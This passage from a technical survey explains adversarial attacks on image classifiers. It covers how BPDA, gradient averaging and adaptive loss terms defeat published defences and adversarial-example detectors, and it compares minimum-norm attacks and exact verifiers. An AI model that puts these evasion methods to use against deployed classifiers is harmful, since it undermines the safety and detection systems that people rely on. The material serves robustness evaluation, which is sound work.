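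Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence, including the rounding, in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the derivative of the rounding step with that of a similar smooth function. Rounding changes its input only moderately, so the simplest choice is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In the example, the gradient of the lead becomes (−3, −4), and gradient descent raises the two pixels in that proportion. The first pixel crosses 0.5 after a total distance of 0.33. The attack now succeeds, but it overestimates the minimum distance of 0.2 because the identity function does not depend on where the rounding thresholds lie.

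The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective.

Some defences need a more specific stand-in. Thermometer encoding represents each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.031, the defence had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack. An attack using the ramp reduced this to 0%. Adding adversarial training had raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but the new attack lowered it to 30%, well below what the same training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

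### Averaging over randomness

If a defence changes the image or the network at random, the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by computing the gradient for several draws at each step and following the average. Suppose the gradient for a pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, compared with 15% for the average of 10 draws and less than 0.1% for the average of 100.

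Averaging the gradient over ten random draws per step defeated stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Another defence resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph at random. An attack by its designers on a small fixed set of these patterns left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more as computationally "impossible". Averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten runs.

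Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't help with the rounding layer on its own, because the gradient is zero on every draw. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from randomly chosen patches of clean images, is both random and non-differentiable, so the attack on it averaged gradients over draws and replaced the quilting step with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

### Nine defences from one conference

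Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. By their count, the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks. For CIFAR-10, the L∞ limit was 0.031, or 0.015 for cascade adversarial training.

| Defence | Cause of useless gradients | Images | Accuracy left |
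|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Non-differentiable | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Iterated | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Iterated | MNIST | 55% |
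| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. It finds that image by gradient descent, so an attacker has to differentiate through the whole search. Its designers tried this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which fooled their strongest version on fewer than 5% of images, even though the attack does not limit how much it can change an image.

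Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by optimising the generator's input z instead of the pixels:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z))

Every candidate G(z) is then an image that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. Searching over these candidates always found an adversarial example, at an average L2 distortion of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 on the undefended network. The real defence searches imperfectly, and its errors change these images enough that they are no longer adversarial. Against the real defence, BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, with distortions of up to about 4. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on the defence not working as designed.

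### Why minimal examples are fragile

Even with perfect gradients, an example with a confidence κ of zero sits just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the correct label. Suppose that a filter removes a share s of the change to an image, and that the classifier is linear with an original lead of m. The label stays wrong only if:

(1 − s)(m + κ) > m, or s < κ/(m + κ)

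With κ = 0, removing any part of the change undoes the attack. In the cat and dog example, where m is 2, an adversarial example with κ = 2 still works after almost half of its change is removed.

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues designed, exploits this fragility. It simplifies an image by rounding its pixels to fewer levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then compares the network's probabilities for the original and the simplified image and rejects the input if they differ too much.

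Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested a 2×2-pixel median filter. Filtering alone reduced the success rate of the targeted L2 attack from 99.9% to 2.2% on MNIST and from 100% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. They also tried to detect all three Carlini-Wagner attacks by comparing the model's predictions with and without the filter. This correctly identified whether an image had been attacked for 98.8% of MNIST images and 87.5% of CIFAR-10 images, but it also rejected 20% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They explain that the defence works so well partly because these attacks change the image as little as possible.

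A later detector with several filters and a more accurate CIFAR-10 network supports this explanation. With a threshold set to reject at most 5% of clean images, it caught every successful Carlini-Wagner L2 example, but only 55% of the iterative gradient-sign examples and 21% of the single-step ones, which had larger distortions.

Minimal examples are also recognisable by their gradients. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, measure the gradient of the cross-entropy for whatever label the network predicts. Saturation makes this gradient tiny for confidently classified clean images, while an example just past the boundary has a noticeably larger one. This difference follows from the example's low confidence, so an attacker could probably remove it by raising κ, although Li and colleagues treat it as an intrinsic property of L2 adversarial examples.

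### Attacks on feature squeezing

None of these detection rates accounts for an attacker who knows about the filters. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) built the median filter into the network it attacked. The filter passes the gradient back to the pixel that supplied the median value, so the Carlini-Wagner attack works through it. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it.

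Rounding passes back no gradient, so He et al. ran the attack on the network without the rounding layer. After every step they checked whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and they repeated the search from random starting points. This succeeded on every image. On MNIST, rounding to black and white raised the average distortion from 1.38 to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, rounding to eight levels per colour raised it from 0.214 to 0.945.

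They then attacked a detector that combined both filters and again succeeded on every image, with average distortions of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 0.945 for rounding alone. An image that passes the combined detector will normally still be misclassified after rounding, so 0.945 must have been well above the true minimum. On average, the detector scored the altered CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious than the originals.

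An attacker may not need to know about the filters. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher κ on 100 images from each collection. The table shows how often the untargeted examples both fooled the network and passed the detector.

| Images | κ | Success | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
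| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Feature squeezing makes an attacker use larger changes. On CIFAR-10, reaching a 96% success rate required about five times the distance of the examples with κ = 10, although Sharma and Chen describe the visible distortion as minimal. Adding a penalty on the L1 norm helped at lower confidence, raising the attack's success rate on MNIST with κ = 20 from 15% to 80%.

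### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used their ordinary L2 attack, assuming the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. One detector that had caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks on CIFAR-10 caught 81% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it rejected 28% of clean images.

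They then adapted the attack to each detector. If a detector is a network whose output D is positive for suspicious images, they treat "suspicious" as an extra class with the logit:

Z_extra = (D + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the enlarged network predicts the extra class exactly when the detector flags the input. The ordinary attack can then target a wrong class in the enlarged network, and any adversarial example it finds also evades the detector.

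This failed against a detector that runs the network repeatedly with dropout and measures how much the probabilities vary; the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Because it uses probabilities, the search again had no suitable value of c. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random choices of which neurons to switch off and added up the logit margins of the resulting networks. Once these networks all agree on the target class, little variation is left to detect. This version succeeded 98% of the time.

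The table compares average L2 distortions for targeted attacks with and without some of the detectors.

| Detector | Images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
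| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The density detector flags images whose internal representation is unlike that of the training images. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals. The dropout detector raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break, though they still found the CIFAR-10 changes imperceptible.

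How well blurring works as a defense depends on whether the attack accounts for it. A filter that averages each three-by-three block of pixels corrected 80% of the low-confidence adversarial examples, and an attacker unaware of it needed three times the distortion to get past it. But the filter is a convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner could include it in the network they attacked, and the attack then needed no extra distortion.

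Combining detectors adds little. He et al. combined three on CIFAR-10, which raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. They suspect the gain was small because adversarial examples transfer between detectors, since most of the examples made to evade either of two of the detectors also evaded the third.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A failed standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all thirteen they examined. They had not picked these defences for being easy to break, but they had chosen them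 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail.

Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They attacked the whole defence where possible, including any preprocessing, and added extra terms to the loss only when necessary. They also checked whether a higher loss meant a stronger attack. Where gradients remained poor, they sometimes used attacks that need only the network's outputs. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

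### Tests for a failed attack

Detecting a failed attack is easier to automate. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. A single gradient step may beat many small ones, random guesses may find errors that a gradient attack misses, or examples transferred from another network may beat a direct attack. The simplest sign for the Carlini-Wagner attack is any success rate below 100%, because the attack has no distance limit.

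Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six measurements.

| Measurement | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a stand-in such as BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over random draws |
| An earlier image succeeded but the final one does not | Return the best image found |
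| The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its range in the last 10 steps | Use more or larger steps |
| The example fools a substitute but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with unlimited distance | Change the loss |

The PGD attacks in four widely used libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. Carlini's program avoids this error because it stores the successful image closest to the original.

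Pintor and colleagues then repaired the tests of seven defences, using 100 images for each. The accuracy of a network that compresses its inputs as JPEG files fell from 74% to 1%. The original test had run DeepFool on the network without compression. DeepFool's examples stop just past the decision boundary, so few still fooled the network after compression. For a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, averaging over 2,000 random points and taking more steps lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. Some of the warnings persisted, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower than 9%.

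Their results also show that changing the loss is not a general remedy. A distilled network kept 99% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% with the difference-of-logits ratio. On a defence that rejects suspicious images, the order was reversed, with 3% accuracy for cross-entropy and 68% for the ratio.

The measurement with unlimited distance is the hardest to interpret. It gave a warning on all six of the recent robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they call those evaluations unreliable. The warning proves that the optimiser can get stuck somewhere in the space of all images, but not that it missed an error within 8/255, the limit for which the classifiers' designers had reported robustness. A classifier that triggers no warnings may still not be robust, because the six measurements detect only known kinds of failure.

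## Faster minimal-distortion attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack spends most of its time searching for the penalty constant c, because it runs a complete optimisation for each value it tries. Later attacks avoid this search. Some replace the penalty with a direct limit on the distance, which they adjust after every step, while others keep a penalty but update its weight during a single run. All of them also drop the tanh variable and keep the pixels in range by clipping or projection.

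### Decoupled Direction and Norm

The attack in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), DDN for short, moves the image around on a sphere centred on the original and changes the sphere's radius ε as it goes. Each step first looks at the current label. If the label is wrong, the radius shrinks to (1 − γ)ε, and otherwise it grows to (1 + γ)ε. The attack then updates the change δ with the gradient g of the correct class's cross-entropy:

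δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂
δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂

The first line takes a step of length α, and the second rescales the result to the new radius. Finally, the attack clips the pixels and rounds them to the 256 brightness levels. It returns the closest misclassified image it found.

DDN uses cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner had abandoned, but avoids two of its drawbacks. The size of the gradient no longer matters because DDN normalises it, and the loss cannot outweigh the distance because whether the radius shrinks depends only on the predicted label. However, if the gradient rounds to zero, as it can on a distilled network, DDN has no direction to follow.

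The cat, dog and fox example shows three steps. Suppose the image has two pixels. Raising the first by a lowers the cat's lead over dog to 2 − 4a, and raising the second by b lowers its lead over fox to 3 − 10b. The nearest misclassified image is labelled fox, at a distance of 0.3. To keep the example short, the radius starts at 0.4, γ is 0.2 and every step has length 0.4.

| Step | Label before | New radius | Gradient direction | New change | Cat's lead over fox |
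|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.480 | (0.74, 0.68) | (0.353, 0.325) | −0.25 |
| 2 | fox | 0.384 | (0.17, 0.99) | (0.194, 0.331) | −0.31 |
| 3 | fox | 0.307 | (0.09, 1.00) | (0.092, 0.293) | 0.07 |

The first gradient points between the two rival classes. Once "fox" is the most likely class, it dominates the cross-entropy, and the gradient turns towards the second pixel. Each step adds length in that direction, and the rescaling shrinks the rest of the change. After the third step the label is "cat" again, so the fourth step raises the radius to 0.369, which is enough to change the label to "fox" and slightly smaller than the second step's 0.384. One decrease and one increase together multiply the radius by 1 − γ², so the radius gradually shrinks as the attack moves back and forth across the boundary.

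In the paper's experiments, ε starts at 1 and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. The paper sets γ to 0.05 because a hundred decreases of 5% shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness levels, which is small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original image in one value by one level.

The 2018 comparison used Inception v3 and two small networks that Carlini and Wagner designed. The table gives the average untargeted L2 distortion and the time for 1,000 images.

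| Images | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 in 14 min | 1.456 in 1.5 s | 1.424 in 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 in 30 min | 0.150 in 4.7 s | 0.148 in 48 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 in 35 h | 0.383 in 10 min | 0.362 in 99 min |

A gradient takes about the same time in DDN and Carlini-Wagner, so DDN is faster only because it needs fewer of them. DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images with 100 steps and on none with 300. Its lead on ImageNet is less certain than it appears in the table, since Carlini and Wagner had reported an average distortion of 0.32 for their own attack on the same network. With the hardest target for each image, 1,000 steps of DDN gave distortions of 2.53 on MNIST and 0.405 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.54 and 0.391 for Carlini-Wagner.

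Neither Carlini-Wagner nor DDN reliably finds the nearest misclassified input on a defended network. On an MNIST network trained with PGD examples, the average L2 distance was 2.08 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest distance for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the average to 1.69.

DDN was developed partly for adversarial training, and it is fast enough for that use. The DDN paper trained networks on examples from 100-step attacks, with the distance capped at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. Under the three attacks combined, the MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy at an L2 distortion of 1.5, and the CIFAR-10 network kept 67.6% at 0.5. The PGD-trained networks kept 67.3% and 56.1%, but they were trained against L∞ changes, so the L2 test disadvantages them.

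### Fast Adaptive Boundary

Croce and Hein (2019) extended DeepFool in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Their attack, FAB, uses the same linear estimate of the nearest boundary, so it would choose fox at once in the example. Unlike DeepFool, FAB accounts for the pixel limits when it calculates the nearest point on the boundary, and after the first misclassification it steps back towards the original image and continues from there.

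FAB has no penalty constant and needs few steps, but each step requires a gradient for every class. A hundred steps on CIFAR-10 take about 1,000 backward passes. This is impractical on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so tests there use a version that tries a few target classes in turn.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) combines DDN's changing radius with Carlini and Wagner's logit difference. Let L be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and δ* the shortest successful change so far. The attack, FMN, sets the radius by one of three rules:

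no error found yet: ε = ‖δ‖₂ + L/‖∇L‖₂
error found earlier, label now correct: ε ← (1 + γ)ε
label now wrong: ε ← min((1 − γ)ε, ‖δ*‖₂)

The first rule adds the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the distance already covered. For the cat image, L is 2 and its gradient has length 4, so the first radius is 0.5, whereas DDN starts from a preset value. FMN also reduces γ almost to zero during the run, which makes the swings across the boundary smaller. It shortens δ when δ is longer than ε but doesn't stretch it when it is shorter, as DDN does. Such stretching causes problems in other norms, and FMN works for L0, L1 and L∞ as well as L2.

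The logit difference is a disadvantage in the example. Its gradient depends only on the strongest rival, dog, so FMN raises only the first pixel and settles near the dog boundary, 0.5 away. DDN finds fox because cross-entropy depends on both rivals. FMN can avoid this problem if it starts from an image that already has the label "fox".

The FMN paper compared attacks after 1,000 queries (forward passes) on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows each attack's median L2 distortion with its settings held fixed across all images. IBP is a training method based on provable bounds.

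| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ | 5.15 | 2.01 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 | 3.71 | 2.62 | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, IBP | – | 1.15 | 16.30 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and extra data | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.91 |

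Carlini-Wagner does badly here partly because it used 250 steps for each value of c, so the budget of 1,000 queries covered only about four of its nine values. On an undefended MNIST network of the same design, the full attack reached a median of 1.41 in the DDN comparison. The table is therefore good evidence that Carlini-Wagner is a poor choice for 1,000 queries, but not that it finds worse examples with a larger budget.

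FMN and DDN performed about equally well under L2. FMN was better on three networks, DDN on three, and they tied on one. When the researchers chose the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, FMN matched or beat DDN on every network except IBP. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images make FMN less effective on networks like IBP. FMN's larger gains were under L1, where DDN doesn't apply.

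### Learning the penalty weight

Rony, who had led the work on DDN, returned to penalties in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), which adapts a standard method from constrained optimisation. That method solves a penalised problem approximately, adjusts the weight according to how far the solution violates the constraint, and starts again from that solution. This alternation was too slow for an attack, so the paper's version, ALMA, adjusts the weight at every step.

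ALMA replaces the plain logit difference with the difference-of-logits ratio, with its sign reversed. Call this ratio d. It is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. ALMA minimises the distance plus the penalty P(d):

P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6, if d ≥ 0
P(d) = μd/(1 − ρd), if d < 0

Here μ is the weight and ρ controls how steeply the penalty rises. In a run of 1,000 steps, each step moves μ a tenth of the way towards the slope of the penalty:

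μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1P′(d)

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. At d = 0.5 the slope is 2.125, so μ rises to about 1.11. At d = −0.5 the slope is 0.44, so μ falls to 0.94. On the boundary the slope equals μ, so μ stays the same. ALMA thus raises the weight μ while the attack is failing and lowers it while the attack is succeeding. The Carlini-Wagner search adjusts its weight in the same way, but between complete runs.

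The averaging prevents sudden jumps in μ. On one MNIST image, the final distance was 2.13 without it and 1.71 with it. If ALMA has found no adversarial example and d has fallen by less than 5% in ten steps, it also raises ρ by 20%. ALMA sizes its first step to move the image by an L2 distance of 0.1, and starts reducing the step size only after it first finds an adversarial example.

The next table gives Rony and colleagues' median L2 distortions. Carlini-Wagner ran for 9 × 10,000 steps and the other attacks ran for 1,000, although FAB's 1,000 steps took 10,000 backward passes in total.

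| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FAB | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 2.28 | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | – | 0.97 | 3.34 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
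| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

This is a fairer test of Carlini-Wagner, and on five of the seven networks its median distortion was within about 0.1 of the best. It did much worse on the two MNIST networks trained against L∞ changes. On the TRADES network its median was almost 50% above ALMA's, and on CROWN-IBP it found an adversarial example for fewer than 3% of images. Cutting the steps per value of c from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the TRADES median to 3.32 but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

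ALMA was the only attack in this L2 comparison to succeed on every image of all four MNIST networks, but DDN had a smaller median L2 distance on the CROWN-IBP network. ALMA's median there rose to 4.96 when it ran for 100 steps instead of 1,000. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the median distance was 0.35 for ALMA, 0.50 for DDN and 0.57 for Carlini-Wagner.

### Primal-dual attacks

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, also update the weight during the run, but their rule depends only on the label. They describe the attack as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise

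λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · ln(1 + e^L), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

where L is again the correct class's lead. The other player sets the weights. It raises λ₂ while the label is correct and lowers it once the label is wrong. (The printed formula gives this player the opposite aim, but the text describes the rule as here.) Its updates multiply the weights instead of adding to them, so they always stay positive.

The loss is a smooth function of the logit difference. It differs only by a constant from the untargeted form of f7, one of the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner tested. Like cross-entropy, it keeps decreasing after the input crosses the decision boundary, but this matters less when the weight changes at every step.

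The basic attack, PDGD, uses Adam to adjust the pixels. A second version, PDPGD, leaves the distance out of the gradient. It takes a step on the loss alone and then shortens the whole change:

δ ← max(1 − λ/‖δ‖₂, 0) · δ

Here λ is λ₁/λ₂ times the step size. If λ is 0.1, a change of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4, and any change shorter than 0.1 becomes zero. Under L2, this shortening has much the same effect as using the gradient of the distance. Shortening is more useful for L0, L1 and L∞, where a different rule replaces a gradient that is missing or badly behaved.

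Matyasko and Chau ran 500 steps from each of 10 random starting points and then refined the best result for another 500. Carlini-Wagner ran for 9 × 10,000 steps, DDN ran for 10,000 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and FAB ran 100 steps from each of 100 starting points. These are average L2 distortions on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network already misclassified.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FAB | Primal-dual |
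|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ | 2.08 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 | 2.34 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.698 | 0.685 |

On MNIST the primal-dual attack took 122 seconds, compared with 254 for DDN and 3,758 for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10 it took 1,157 seconds, seven times as long as DDN, and its distances were 3% to 7% shorter. Part of that gain may come from the restarts, which DDN didn't have. Using 100 starting points shortened the CIFAR-10 distances by at most another 1% and took 10,054 seconds, about two thirds of Carlini-Wagner's time.

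The pattern is the same as in the ALMA comparison. On most networks the new attacks mainly save time, because the distances from the full Carlini-Wagner attack are within several per cent of theirs. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ changes, however, the Carlini-Wagner distance is almost twice as large, so anyone who relied on that attack alone would badly overestimate the network's robustness to L2 changes.

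### Tuned FMN and minimum-norm APGD

For their 2024 comparison of losses, Mura and colleagues built HO-FMN, a version of FMN in which the loss, the optimiser and the rule for reducing the step size can be changed, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, a program tries 32 groups of settings on a sample of images to find the one with the smallest median distance. After eight trials, it uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. HO-FMN starts with an infinite radius instead of FMN's linear estimate, because with another loss the estimate would require a second gradient.

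On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the best of three tuned versions of FMN lowered robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original did. It also beat the better of two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) on seven of the nine. But tuning one combination on a batch of 128 images took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack, and each new network needs its own tuning.

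Mura and colleagues also measured distances with APGD on one network, by repeating the attack while halving the range of budgets five times for each image. With cross-entropy this took 18 seconds and gave a median L∞ distance of 0.054. Tuned FMN took 5 seconds, excluding the tuning, and gave 0.053. The difference in distance may not be real, because five halvings can only locate the boundary to within 1/255, or about 0.004.

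The repeated fixed-budget approach had already done well under L2 in the ALMA comparison. A targeted version of APGD reached median distortions of 1.31 on the undefended MNIST network and 0.91 on the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network, just below ALMA's 1.32 and 0.92. It needed 13,000 gradients on the first network and 6,200 on the second, and its median of 3.36 on the TRADES network was far above ALMA's.

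Scionis and colleagues removed this repetition in July 2026 with APGD_min, a minimum-norm form of APGD. It takes APGD's usual steps but changes the radius for each image as it runs. The first radius is FMN's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. The radius then shrinks towards the shortest successful change after a success and grows after a failure, and these adjustments get smaller over the run. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the closest adversarial example it has found.

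APGD_min can use either cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits ratio as its loss, and only the second retains anything of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference. Scionis and colleagues combine both versions with other attacks. A program divides a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the available attacks, always adding passes where they improve the result most per pass. For L2 and a total of 4,000 passes per image, it gave 1,600 to APGD_min, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,000 to ALMA. It gave none to DDN or FMN, which were also available, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was not among the candidates.

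## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

Comparing attacks shows which one finds the smallest change, but not how far that change is from the true minimum. Exact verification measures this gap on small networks.

### Exact minima on small networks

Carlini and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to search for adversarial examples closer to the original images than those Carlini-Wagner found. They tested ten images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each, on a network with about 20,000 weights that labels 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They then repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table gives average distances for the searches that finished.

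| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Carlini-Wagner | Exact minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Under L∞, the attack missed the minimum by about 12% on average, but in many cases the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the attack's. If the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for other labels on the same image, so trying all nine labels protects less against a bad result than nine independent attempts would. Gradient descent found the true minimum when its first step went towards it, but random first steps helped little.

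The attack was still a good way to compare the two networks. In the 35 L∞ cases that finished for both, adversarial training raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average distance the attack found from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

The 12% figure may not hold for harder images. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 for the searches Reluplex finished but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished the cases where an adversarial example was close to the original image. The experiment also used the Carlini-Wagner objective with L∞ and L1 distances. The original L2 attack may come closer to the true minimum, because the squared L2 distance has a smooth gradient, but the experiment didn't test this.

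Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a verifier that is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It gives each ReLU unit an on/off variable a. If the unit's input z always lies between l and u, these constraints describe its output v exactly:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u · a, v ≤ z − l · (1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

They force v to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The variable a is unnecessary when the bounds prove that z has the same sign for every allowed image. On one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of only 121 units per image needed it.

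Tjeng and colleagues used the verifier to count exactly how many test images an attacker can get misclassified within an L∞ limit, and compared this count with the number PGD found. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist changes up to the limit shown. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network mislabels without an attack.

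| L∞ limit | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's minimal distortion was close to the distortion limit. An attack can therefore fail on many images at one limit and still overestimate their minimal distortions only slightly.

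In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) used the same verifier to measure the error in distance. They ran seven methods, including Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and PGD, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest result for each image. Their 18 networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. On average, the closest result was 4.09% farther from the original image than the exact L∞ minimum on MNIST and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10. Each attack alone, including Carlini-Wagner, must have been at least this far off on average.

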